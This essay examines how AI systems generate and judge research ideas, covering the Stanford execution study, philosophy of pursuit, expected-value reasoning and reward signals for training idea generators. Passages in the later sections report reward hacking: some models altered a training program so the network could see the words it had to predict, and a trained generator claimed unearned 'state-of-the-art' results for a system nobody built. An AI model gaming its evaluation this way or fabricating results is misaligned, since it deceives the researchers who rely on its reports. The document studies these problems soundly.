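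Selection could therefore have caused the fall only if whoever selected the ideas made some of the same errors as the reviewers. Claude may have made some of them, because Si and colleagues chose it as the ranker after it correctly told accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71% of the time. But its rankings of the study's own ideas matched the reviewers' only 53% of the time, so it probably didn't select strongly for what they liked. Si's choices may have matched the reviewers' tastes better, since the hand-picked set scored higher overall (5.3 compared with 4.8).

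Luck could also have affected which ideas people carried out. The 24 model ideas they carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness in the first stage, compared with about 5.5 for each of the two full sets of 49 model ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If these differences came from lucky and unlucky reviews, the model ideas' scores would tend to fall in the second stage and the human ideas' scores would tend to rise.

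To gauge how much this matters, one can replace the first-stage scores of the executed ideas with the averages for the full sets. The table shows how much further scores fell for the model's ideas than for the human ones under each method. The ranges cover the two sets of model ideas.

| Score | Extra fall, using executed ideas' first scores | Extra fall, using full-set averages |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.93–1.09 |
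| Excitement | 1.84 | 1.21–1.48 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 1.04–1.13 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.70–1.19 |

By this estimate, luck could account for about 40% of the extra fall in effectiveness and almost none of the extra fall in novelty. The true share may be smaller, because the executed model ideas may really have been better than the rest of their set.

### Other explanations for the gap

If persuasive writing raised the scores of the model's ideas, those scores should fall once someone else writes the paper. Si and colleagues tried to keep writing style from affecting the scores by having a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts could then tell the model's ideas from human ones 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the rewriting was meant to preserve the content, and the model's proposals were about 30% longer than the human ones, so the added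 detail may have been persuasive in itself.

One of the model's proposals, for example, included a plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a first-stage reviewer said this could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the rater instead, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened with six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out barely changes the results, so changes of this kind explain little of the gap.

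The model may also have lacked practical knowledge of what works, which would explain why its methods did worse than expected when someone ran them. Some of its plans also contained practical mistakes, such as relying on a dataset that doesn't exist. But its plans didn't need much more repair than the human ones overall. The researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to the model's ideas and 2.9 to the human ideas.

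These data can't separate the effects of missing knowledge and persuasive detail, and both may have contributed. A method with little merit and an impressive description would score well at first and then fail. To separate the two effects, reviewers would have to score the same method with and without the extra detail before anyone ran it.

Stricter standards for finished work should lower the scores of both groups. They could explain the 0.63 points that the human ideas lost overall, and so about a third of the 1.98 points that the model's ideas lost. They don't explain why the model's ideas fell on the other scores, where the human ideas barely changed, unless reviewers had initially given the model's more ambitious claims more benefit of the doubt.

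The human authors probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked the idea they submitted in the top 43% of their past ideas. This makes the model's early lead less impressive, but it doesn't explain the gap, because a mediocre idea should score lower at both stages.

As with Co-Scientist's ratings, judging Claude's ranking would require carrying out some low-ranked ideas too. Otherwise, the experiment can't show whether high-ranked ideas produce better results than low-ranked ones or are only more appealing.

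### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and current models are far more capable. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment in which people carry out ideas from 2026 models. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to carry out ideas from newer models, mainly to find out whether the results could help produce better ideas. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the software ran over 90% of the ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus on one of two problems. This shows that the ideas were specific enough to run, but not that they worked.

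*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from newer AI agents with human papers from 2026. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated the proposals 11 points lower. Their ratings for execution were 8 points lower for proposals that matched a human idea and 15 points lower for those that didn't. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the ratings measure only how promising they looked. In the Stanford study, the model's proposals scored higher than the human ones before anyone carried them out. The choice of human ideas may explain much of the difference between the studies, since a published paper usually reflects months of work, while an idea written for the Stanford study took about five and a half hours.

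*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares finished economics papers written by AI with published ones written by people. It attributes 29% of the quality gap to execution and the rest to the ideas. This fits the view that weak ideas are the main problem, but language models did the scoring and may be poor judges of both ideas and execution.

### Refining ideas before testing them

Carrying out an idea is expensive, so some researchers try to improve proposals first. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a small language model write 16 ideas on each of ten topics, then compared ways of choosing which to refine into fuller proposals. The same model scored the results, partly on whether each proposal specified a method, data, a measure of success and an existing method to compare against.

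Without refinement, none of the ideas reached the score Zhang counted as strong, even when the model picked the best ones. Refining every candidate produced 21.8 strong, distinct ideas per run. Refining four per topic produced 22.2 if the four were chosen at random and 23.7 if the program chose them to be promising and different from one another. Random choice did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from refinement.

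Judges from other model families also favored refined ideas in a sample of 72, though they disagreed about which refined ideas were best. Zhang cautions that a high score shows that a proposal is a plausible starting point, not that the finished project would succeed. A refined proposal can score higher simply because it fills in the details the judge looks for. Still, the Stanford reviewers often criticized finished projects for missing comparisons, so adding the right ones to the proposal could help. A test of this would randomly assign researchers to carry out either the original or the refined version of the same idea.

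Refining an idea on paper also can't replace what researchers learn from their own results. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) trace how several published ideas changed during the research. In one project, researchers wanted a system that could turn tables into sentences after training on only a few hundred examples. Their first system copied the values reasonably well but wrote ungrammatical text around them. The researchers learned that copying was the easy part, so they combined the copying mechanism with a language model that had already learned to write.

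Li and Chen also gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each with the version the researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature didn't prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have worked better, but the judge had no information about which changes the researchers had made because an experiment had failed.

The Stanford researchers did not allow changes to the method because they wanted to test the original ideas. An ordinary research team could have repaired or dropped a failing method after the first week, so the final scores probably understate what both groups of ideas could have led to. The study doesn't show which group would have gained more from such revisions.

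## Worth pursuing versus likely to be true

A research idea may be worth trying even if the results disappoint. Precision doesn't capture this, because every false hypothesis counts as a failure, however valuable it would have been if true. Someone could therefore object that truth is the wrong target for a hypothesis generator, and that a generator rewarded only for being right would propose things everyone already expects.

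The easiest way to make a claim more probable is to make it less specific. The invented claim that compound K slows pancreatic tumors in mice had a probability of 20%. The claim that it has some effect on some kind of cell at some dose is nearly certain, but nobody would pay to test it. Yang and Shi saw a mild version of this when Claude Sonnet kept the claims it judged most likely to be true, most of which other models already predicted.

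The philosopher Karl Popper built much of his account of science on this trade-off. A theory with more content rules out more possible observations, so it is less probable and easier to refute. He wanted scientists to propose bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them. But improbability alone doesn't make a hypothesis valuable. The claim that compound K shrinks tumors by exactly 31.4% is much less probable than the claim that it shrinks them by about 30%, but hardly more useful.

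### What makes an idea worth pursuing

In 1980, most doctors thought that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless began investigating whether bacteria caused many ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they did. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) argues that they were right to begin even though the evidence then favored the acid theory. Marshall and Warren also had a specific reason to doubt the 1954 study, which hadn't used the silver stain that makes these bacteria visible. Philosophers like this case because it turned out well, and the many unlikely hypotheses that failed are harder to remember.

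Fleisher builds on the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction, from the 1970s, between accepting a theory, which requires evidence for it, and pursuing it, which requires only a good reason to work on it. Laudan judged whether a line of research deserved pursuit by how quickly it had been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that this rate depends partly on how many people are doing the research. General relativity made little progress between about 1925 and 1955, when most physicists were working on other things, and then revived. Their objection applies only if Laudan's test rules out slow-moving theories, but he may have meant only that fast progress is enough to justify pursuit. A new hypothesis has no rate of progress, so the test suits an established research program, or a generator with a history of tested ideas, better than a single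 proposal.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing which hypotheses to pursue as an economic problem. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes Peirce's 1879 note on the subject as an economic model for selecting research projects. In a later lecture manuscript, transcribed on FromThePage, Peirce wrote that "Proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while testing each one is very costly. Language models have increased the number of proposals without making most of the tests cheaper.

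In *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online extract from his writings, Peirce also says that effort should go to the most rewarding kind of research until its returns fall to those of the next most rewarding, and so on. The ulcer case shows why this rule can favor an improbable theory. Fleisher supposes that the bacterial theory had a probability of about 15% and that almost nobody was working on it. Suppose also that the acid theory had the other 85%, that ten research groups were working on it, and that each group would have a 50% chance of finding the decisive evidence if its theory were true. The tenth group then adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, but it would add 7.5 if it switched to the bacterial theory.

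Fleisher counts neglect as a reason to pursue a theory, but he acknowledges that it is also some evidence against the theory, since other researchers may have considered it and found it unlikely. In *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when researchers treat neglect as decisive evidence against a theory. Many North American earth scientists dismissed continental drift, and research on it largely stopped for 30 years before plate tectonics revived it in the 1960s. In earlier work, Šešelja and Erik Weber concluded that the arguments available when scientists dismissed the theory already made it worth pursuing.

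Fleisher also lists features of a theory that are reasons to work on it but not to believe it. Most testable theories are false, so testability is very weak evidence of truth, but a test will produce new evidence whether or not the theory passes. Even a fact that a theory explains badly can be a reason to work on the theory, because it shows researchers where to look. The physicist Edward Morley greatly improved experimental methods as he kept searching for the ether, a substance that doesn't exist.

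Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, argues that if a hypothesis would explain a great deal, that is mainly a reason to investigate it, not to accept it as true. Nyrup can therefore avoid the difficult question of why better explanations should be true more often.

Duerr and Fischer include explanatory power in a longer list of qualities, along with accuracy, simplicity, coherence and the ability to suggest further research. They ask whether an idea is likely to show these qualities after more work. They contrast this with an earlier account by Šešelja and Christian Straßer, which focuses on whether an idea could become part of a coherent, well-justified body of knowledge. Duerr and Fischer think the earlier account leaves out models that everyone knows to be false, such as Thomas Schelling's highly simplified model of how neighborhoods become segregated. People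 can learn from working on such a model without expecting to accept it as a true description of a city.

Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, puts more weight on the choice of question and method. A research program that addresses an important problem is more worth pursuing than one that would solve many dull ones. Lichtenstein argues that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is better now are often disagreeing about which will be better later, or about which questions matter.

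### Probability, payoff and cost

*On "The Economy of Research"* (2018) summarizes Peirce's advice as comparing the expected benefits of research with its expected costs. A simple version for a single hypothesis is

$$\text{expected value} = pB + N - C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the hypothesis is true, $B$ is the payoff if it is, $N$ is the expected value of what a negative result would teach, and $C$ is the cost of the test. For now, assume that the test always gives the right answer and that a negative result teaches nothing, so $N=0$.

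| Idea | Probability | Payoff | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe idea | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Long shot, as estimated | 0.05 | 40 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long shot, if the estimate is too high | 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The long shot will probably fail, but with a 5% chance of success it is worth almost four times as much as the safe idea. It beats the safe idea only above 2.25% and breaks even at 1.25%, so at 1% it isn't worth testing.

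The objection to truth as a target is partly right, because a laboratory can reasonably prefer an improbable idea. But it needs an accurate estimate of how improbable the idea is, and overestimates do more damage when the potential payoff is large. If an impressive mechanism persuaded a judge to give the long shot a 5% chance instead of 1%, the idea's apparent value would rise by 1.6. The same error of 4 percentage points would add only 0.04 to the apparent value of the safe idea.

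In *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons*, Fleisher argues that people who pursue improbable theories can be courageous rather than reckless if they respond to good reasons for the inquiry. In this example, the difference between courage and recklessness could be as small as a 5% versus a 1% chance that the theory is true, which few people can judge by reading a proposal.

Testing can reveal the difference, but slowly. If a generator's long shots each had a 5% chance of being true, 59 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Those tests would cost 29.5 units, which is less than the payoff from one success. A laboratory with a large budget might be willing to run that many tests, but a doctoral student could spend a whole career on them.

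Real tests also make mistakes. If a test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, as in the earlier example, more than half of these long shots' positive results will be false. Repeating the positive tests solves much of this problem. Because there are few of them, a second, perfect test that costs 0.5 adds only about 0.04 to the average cost per idea. The long shot's expected value is then about 1.1, which is lower than with a perfect first test, mostly because the first test misses a fifth of the true hypotheses.

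### What a negative result is worth

If a negative result has value $L$, then $N=(1-p)L$, and the rule becomes

$$\text{expected value} = pB + (1-p)L - C.$$

If a negative result is worth as much as a positive one, $L=B$ and the probability cancels out. Duerr and Fischer describe a case close to this. Physicists expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they confirmed the Higgs boson or excluded it, so the experiments were worth doing even to those who doubted the particle existed.

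Physicists had built much of their theory around the Higgs boson, so its absence would have forced them to rethink a great deal. Refuting a hypothesis that nobody believed changes very little, and most proposals from a hypothesis generator are of this kind. The information from a test can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A perfect test of a hypothesis with a probability of 50% gives one bit on average, compared with 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 at 1%.

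The value of negative results is also easy to exaggerate. If each one is worth 0.2, the long shot has an expected value of about 0.1 even when its probability is only 1%, so a small allowance for "what we would learn" can make a bad bet look worthwhile. Researchers should say before the test what a negative result would change. For compound K, it might lead the laboratory to stop work on three similar drugs. If a negative result wouldn't change anyone's plans, $L$ is probably close to zero.

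### Objections to a single number

Popper would have rejected the rule because it multiplies by a hypothesis's probability. He argued that a law covering infinitely many cases has a probability of zero, however many tests it has passed, so the rule would give every such law a value of zero. The rule works better for the limited claims that most generators produce, such as that a drug slows tumors in mice.

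Laudan judged research by the problems it solved, not by its probability of being true. He could accept a similar rule in which $p$ was the probability of solving a problem, but he looked at past progress instead of estimating future payoffs. Most of Fleisher's reasons could fit into the rule if the payoff included the benefit to other researchers. A laboratory that counted only its own successes would leave out much of what Fleisher cares about.

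Duerr and Fischer agree that scientists should weigh benefits against costs, but say this usually can't be done by calculation. Lichtenstein thinks criteria such as simplicity and importance are imprecise and conflict, so reasonable scientists may weigh them differently. Two people could agree on the probability that compound K works and still disagree about whether its payoff is 5 or 40.

In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say it is rational for a person or group to pursue something if doing so serves their goals. If one theory does better on one goal, a rival does better on another, and neither goal matters more, there may be no fact about which theory is more worth pursuing. They also point out that the best single project may be a poor choice if it would use up the whole budget and the same money would pay for two other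 good projects that are worth more together.

A laboratory can fix the budget problem fairly easily by comparing the total values of the sets of projects it can afford. The problem of incomparable goals is harder, but the laboratory still has to choose, and the rule can show when a disagreement affects the choice. If everyone accepts the payoff of 40 and estimates the long shot's probability at between 3% and 8%, the long shot beats the safe idea on every estimate. If the estimates range from 1% to 8%, the laboratory needs better evidence about the probability before it argues about anything else.

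### Judged promise as a measure of worth

A judge who rates novelty, feasibility and impact doesn't claim to measure truth. Impact is roughly the benefit, feasibility reflects part of the resources needed, and novelty may be a sign that few others are working on the idea. Duerr and Fischer want competent, impartial people to weigh much the same considerations. The preference for simple, broad explanations can mislead someone about what is true, but it may even be sensible when deciding what to test next. A low success rate wouldn't show that the judge had failed, since a laboratory that tested only long shots like the one in the table could be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still do very well.

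This is a good defense of scoring ideas on more than probability, but a weaker one of the scores that most generators use, because many of them leave out probability or mix it with everything else. The rule multiplies probability by payoff, so a hypothesis that can't be true gets no credit for its impact. Adding ratings, as Yang and Shi did with novelty and quality, lets a high rating make up for a low one. Ratings of 10 for impact and 1 for plausibility have the same sum as ratings of 5 and 6, but the products are 10 and 30.

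Scores for individual ideas also don't account for what other laboratories are doing. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models proposed similar ideas. If many laboratories rely on these models, a hypothesis that looks neglected in the published literature may already be at the top of a dozen other laboratories' lists. Testing it would then be more like joining the tenth group on the acid theory than starting work on the bacterial one. Bisht and colleagues also cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics under study by 4.6%.

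One failed idea doesn't prove it was a bad bet, but many failures together can show that a judge was too optimistic. If a judge gives each of a hundred independent ideas a 5% chance and none works, the estimates were almost certainly too high. In the Stanford study, reviewers were much less excited about the language model's ideas once people had carried them out. This counts against the reviewers' early judgments of worth as well as truth. The evidence isn't decisive, because 24 ideas that each had a 5% chance of a major success would produce none about 29% of the time.

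Ratings of how promising an idea seems probably reflect some of what makes it worth pursuing, especially its importance and feasibility. They are least reliable on how likely the idea is to be true, which is the judgment persuasive detail can most easily distort. Optimizing a generator for high ratings is likely to make them even less reliable on this point.

### Asking about truth and value separately

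A laboratory can ask for four estimates instead of one score: the probability that the hypothesis is true, the payoff if it is, what a negative result would change, and the cost of a test. Different judges can make the estimates, so that someone who finds an idea exciting doesn't unconsciously rate it as more likely to be true.

The evidence for doing this is indirect but encouraging. In studies by Sinhahajari and colleagues and by Yang and Shi, separate ratings revealed weaknesses that barely showed in the overall scores.

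*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, by Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a system that investigates simulated worlds with invented scientific laws. One agent proposes several hypotheses with different levels of risk, and another decides which would be most useful to test. This separation helps Rowstron and Chadha tell whether a failure came from bad hypotheses or from a bad choice among them. They don't claim that real research teams should copy the design.

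Payoff estimates need particular care because tests rarely correct them. Someone who says a hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true will lose credibility if such hypotheses keep failing. But if a hypothesis is false, nobody finds out whether it would have been worth as much as claimed. A generator trained to maximize the whole rule could learn to predict enormous payoffs for claims that almost always fail. It would be safer to have someone else estimate the payoff, preferably before reading the argument that the hypothesis is true.

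### Discounting by the generator's record

The probability should depend on how similar ideas have turned out. One simple method is to group a generator's tested ideas by score and count how many in each group were true. If about 10% of ideas in the field are true, a laboratory could estimate the probability for a new idea in the group as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+10},$$

where $n$ is the number of tested ideas in the group and $k$ is the number that were true. This treats the 10% base rate as though it came from ten earlier tests. If 8 of 20 highly rated ideas were true, the estimate is 30%, even if the judge had said 70%. If the generator has had one success in one test, the estimate is only 18%, so a lucky start doesn't count for too much.

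Yang and Shi made a similar correction to their panel's ratings. The replication markets would have benefited from one too, since their prices overestimated the chance of replication on average. Lowering the prices would have removed that bias from the old data, but only new studies could show whether the correction still held.

The record has to be specific to one generator, judge and field, and retraining the generator makes it less relevant. The method is also slow for long shots, because even 20 tests may not produce a success. A laboratory can learn faster by also asking the generator to predict intermediate results, such as whether compound K reaches the tumor. Correct predictions wouldn't show that the drug works, but repeated errors would be a good reason to distrust the generator's larger claims.

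### Testing some ideas at random

A record based only on top-ranked ideas can't show what the judge wrongly rejected. Suppose a generator proposes 200 ideas, and a laboratory tests the top 20 and another 10 chosen at random from the remaining 180. Eight of the top 20 turn out to be true, as does one of the random 10. The judge has done well, because 40% of its top 20 were true compared with about 10% of the rest. But it also seems to have rejected about 18 true ideas, more than the eight it ranked at the top.

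That estimate is very rough. With one success out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the number of true ideas among the 180 ideas is about one to 80. A laboratory would need to pool results from random tests over several years or with other laboratories before relying on the estimate. It should also record how it chose each idea, because a randomly chosen success here counts as 18 true ideas, while a top-ranked success counts as only one.

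Holzmeister and colleagues did something similar when they repeated studies with low market prices as well as high ones. Without the low-priced studies, they couldn't have told whether the market had helped.

Random tests take money from better-looking ideas, so a laboratory with only five tests a year may reasonably skip them. They make more sense when tests are cheap or the laboratory plans to use the same generator for a long time. They are especially useful after the developers have optimized a generator against the judge, because an old record is most likely to mislead then.

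### Keeping the failures

Journals publish few negative results, so language models learn little about what has already failed. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists gave a machine-learning model data from unpublished failed syntheses. The model did better than experienced chemists at predicting conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Failed experiments can contain useful information, at least when people record exactly what they tried.

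Bisht and colleagues recommend recording every AI-generated hypothesis in a central registry before anyone tests it. This would make it harder to announce one success without mentioning ninety failures. But a developer could also register thousands of variations and later point to whichever turned out to be true. The registry would be more informative if each entry included the generator's stated probability, the judge's score and whether anyone planned a test.

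Counting only successes can make a system look better than it is. Rowstron and Chadha score their system by how many of a simulated world's rules it discovers, and keep the best of three runs. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, but the score doesn't fall when a system also submits false rules. As they acknowledge, a system that finds three rules and invents two plausible false ones can score as well as one that submits only the three true rules, although in a real laboratory someone would have to pay to test the false ones.

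A record should include repeat tests too. In another of Rowstron and Chadha's experiments, the system searches for a good material using noisy measurements, and some candidates look excellent only because of a lucky reading. The optimizer's curse can therefore affect results as well as predictions. Unless someone repeats the best measurements, the lucky readings will be recorded as successes and make the generator look more reliable than it is.

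### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a laboratory rejects the clearly bad ideas and draws at random from the rest. This makes sense when a judge can recognize weak ideas but can't rank good ones, which is what some evidence on grant review suggests.

The earlier model with normal errors can be used to estimate roughly how much quality a lottery loses. If the judge's errors vary twice as much as the ideas' quality ($s=2$), the top 10% of a long list have an average quality of about 0.8. Drawing the same number at random from the top 20% gives an average of about 0.6, and drawing from the whole list gives 0. The lottery therefore loses about a fifth of the gain from selection. The absolute loss would be larger with a more accurate judge.

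A lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold reduces the benefit of polishing them further, since a higher score no longer improves their chances. Polish can still help a bad idea pass the threshold, and a lottery can't fix a screening process in which false hypotheses are as likely to pass as true ones.

Two earlier studies suggest that little might be lost by choosing AI-generated ideas by lottery instead of ranking them. Zhang found that choosing ideas for refinement at random worked nearly as well as choosing them deliberately, and the Stanford reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ideas were best. Neither study carried out ideas chosen by lottery and ideas chosen by ranking to compare the results.

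A laboratory doesn't have to use a lottery for every choice. If everyone estimates that one idea has a much higher expected value than the others, the laboratory should test that idea. It could then draw lots among the ideas whose estimated ranges overlap, and compare the test results with the judge's scores to find out whether the judge could have ranked them.

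## Training generators on results instead of judged promise

A laboratory can use a record of past results to decide how far to trust a generator's ideas. Developers can also use results in training, rewarding the generator for how its ideas turned out instead of what a judge thought of them. They have tried or proposed four signals as rewards.

| Signal | What it measures | Wait for a new idea | Have developers trained a generator on it? |
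|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | How much other researchers cite a paper | Years | Yes |
| Later papers | Whether researchers went on to publish something similar | Months to years | Yes |
| Executed experiments | How well the idea works when software carries it out | Under an hour in the main example | Yes |
| Predicted results | What a model expects an experiment to show | None | Not in the studies below |

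The first two avoid the wait by using old papers, whose citations and successors already exist.

### Citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned citations into a reward. They built about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers, with both papers in a pair coming from the same field and year but one having many more citations. They then trained a judge to read the two titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper.

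In the second step, a generator read a recent, highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with each of the others, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

The judge learned to predict citations. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter version rose from 70% to 83% on new pairs of papers, where a pair counted as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. Accuracy rose almost as much on papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended. It also rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched for author and institution or for topic, so the judge hadn't merely learned to recognize famous laboratories or popular subjects.

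The evidence that the generator improved is weaker. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the original's for 81.5% of the starting papers. But when Tong and colleagues trained the generator against a version of the judge that hadn't been trained on citation data, the panel still preferred its ideas 73% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that data. They acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas.

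*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a reward model to predict a paper's citation level from its research goal and idea. A language model extracted the goal and idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, leaving out the results. The five citation levels were based on average citations per year since publication, and ranged from almost none to at least 40. The reward model predicted the correct level 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and 20% for random guessing.

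Some of that accuracy may come from the reward model recognizing popular goals. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data don't show how two ideas for the same goal fared. The goal is fixed during the generator's training, so the reward model can help only through what it has learned about ideas.

Kale and colleagues then had language models judge whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the real paper's idea. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 31% to 52%. The judges agreed that the trained generator was better, but GPT-4.1 judged 82% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 20%.

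One of the sample outputs shows how a generator could exploit this reward. The goal was to detect people who fool face-recognition cameras with photographs or masks. The original model produced a fairly generic plan. The trained model produced a description of a named system with several named modules, including the claim that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. A single example doesn't show how common such claims are, but successful papers often contain them, and a generator can write them without running anything.

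*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a generator can earn undeserved rewards, including polished descriptions, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of completed experiments. Its own reward is based on individual researchers' ratings, so it still measures judged promise, but two of its safeguards would be useful here. A second model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, and proposals are penalized for presenting expected results as established ones. Neutral rewriting would probably not remove a list of unnecessary modules.

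A citation count is an outcome for a paper, since a judge's prediction can be checked against it. For the paper's hypothesis, it is closer to a verdict by many readers. That verdict has some connection with truth, especially in fields where people cite a method because they used it and it worked, but replication studies found citations to be a poor guide to which findings hold up. Tong and colleagues trained their judge only on citations, and it also got better at predicting peer-review scores and online attention. They take this as evidence that scientific taste generalizes, but it would also happen if all three measures reflected what researchers find appealing.

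### Later papers

Another approach is to reward a generator for anticipating what researchers did next. He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, gave a model summaries of two papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that built on both. A language model scored the answer's similarity to the real insight from 1 to 10, and this score was the reward. Jiang's HindSight benchmark also used resemblance to later papers, but only to evaluate ideas.

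He-Yueya and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 language-processing papers from before July 2023, then tested it on 7,504 later papers from eight fields. Before training, the model averaged 4.75, which on their scale means roughly the right topic but not the main contribution. After training, it scored about 35% higher than the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. They used different judge models for training and testing to reduce the risk of reward hacking. Two doctoral students compared 30 pairs of answers and found the trained model's answers closer to the real insights about 90% of the time.

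The task is easier than proposing research from scratch. A language model chose the two earlier papers based on the later one, so the prompt shows which lines of work to combine. The generator, Qwen3-4B, came out in 2025, and its training data may have included some of the test papers even before He-Yueya and colleagues trained it further. But the model they compared it with, Qwen3-4B without that further training, had the same advantage, so this doesn't easily explain the gain.

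As with HindSight, a good idea gets little reward if nobody published anything like it. Suppose 32 research groups start from the same two papers. Thirty each try a conventional idea, a fifth of which work, and two each try an unusual one, half of which work. If journals publish only successes, the literature will contain six conventional papers and one unusual one. A generator rewarded for matching the literature will learn to propose conventional ideas, even though unusual ones are two and a half times as likely to work.

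He-Yueya and colleagues strengthen this pull by keeping only the most cited later paper for each pair of earlier ones. They note that the later paper's insight is one of many possible next steps, and suggest that future measures should give more weight to novelty.

The pull toward the conventional can also curb unsupported claims. In one example, the original model claimed that a change to a language model's attention mechanism would give it reasoning abilities that reinforcement learning could not. The two papers didn't support this. The trained model suggested only that the change might affect how well reinforcement learning works, which is less exciting but probably more likely to be true.

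The reward still doesn't measure whether the claim is true, because the later paper could be wrong. A generator could also raise its score by mentioning every theme the two papers share, if the judge gives credit for overlapping topics.

### Experiments that software can run

In machine learning, a program can sometimes carry out a research idea automatically. In the follow-up to the Stanford study, Si and colleagues built a system that scores ideas by their experimental results. One language model proposes an idea, the same model or another turns it into changes to a working program, and a cluster of computers runs the modified program.

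They set two problems. The first was to train a small language model for 25 minutes so that it predicts text as well as possible. The second was to improve the algorithm that trains another small model to solve math problems, with the reward equal to that model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems.

They first used the scores to guide an evolutionary search, which changes the generator's prompt but not its parameters. In an early round, half of the new ideas had to combine or vary earlier ideas that had beaten the starting program, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of variations grew in later rounds. Within ten rounds, the best accuracy on the math problems rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the first problem, the best idea cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes,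 while human experts had cut it to 2.1 minutes.

The narrow win over the student could be luck, since 69.4% was the highest of hundreds of scores on the same problems. The 21-point gain over the starting program is much too large to dismiss as luck. In a test on the first problem, the search also beat generating the same number of ideas without feedback, so seeing the results did help the generator.

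Reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward worked less well. When Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way, the average accuracy of its ideas on the second problem rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round didn't get better.

The average can rise even if the ideas that run get no better, because an idea that fails to run scores zero. The same rise would occur if the share of ideas that ran went from 53% to 71% and every idea that ran matched the starting program's 48%. The generator may therefore have learned mainly to propose ideas that are easy to implement. Si and colleagues found that ideas the model had reasoned about at length were less likely to run, and its reasoning became much shorter during training.

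Its ideas also became less varied. On the first problem, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the initial round and 119 of 128 by round 68.

This follows from rewarding the average. Suppose a safe idea always gives an accuracy of 50%, while a bold one gives 70% a tenth of the time and otherwise fails to run. Bold ideas average only 7%, so reinforcement learning will favor the safe one. But if the generator writes 128 bold ideas, at least one is almost certain to reach 70%, so a laboratory that can keep only the best result would prefer the bold ideas. The evolutionary search comes closer to serving such a laboratory because it builds on its best ideas and keeps prompting for different ones. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalizing similar ideas during reinforcement learning, among other changes, but saw no clear gain.

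Even real experiments can reward the wrong thing. During early development, the models several times changed the program so that the network could see words it was supposed to predict. The researchers prevented this by fixing how the program measured performance. Some of the gains may also be specific to one small experiment, since the researchers didn't test the best ideas on larger models or other data.

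A good score is also stronger evidence for a method than for the explanation of why it works. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed adding a store of mathematical facts and intermediate results, which it compared to human working memory. The modified program scored 58%, ten points above the starting program. That is evidence that the modified program works better, but showing that the store caused the improvement would require removing it and running the program again.

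### Models that predict results

Where experiments are too slow, developers could train a model to predict their results and use its predictions as the reward. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same published paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a program that searched earlier papers.

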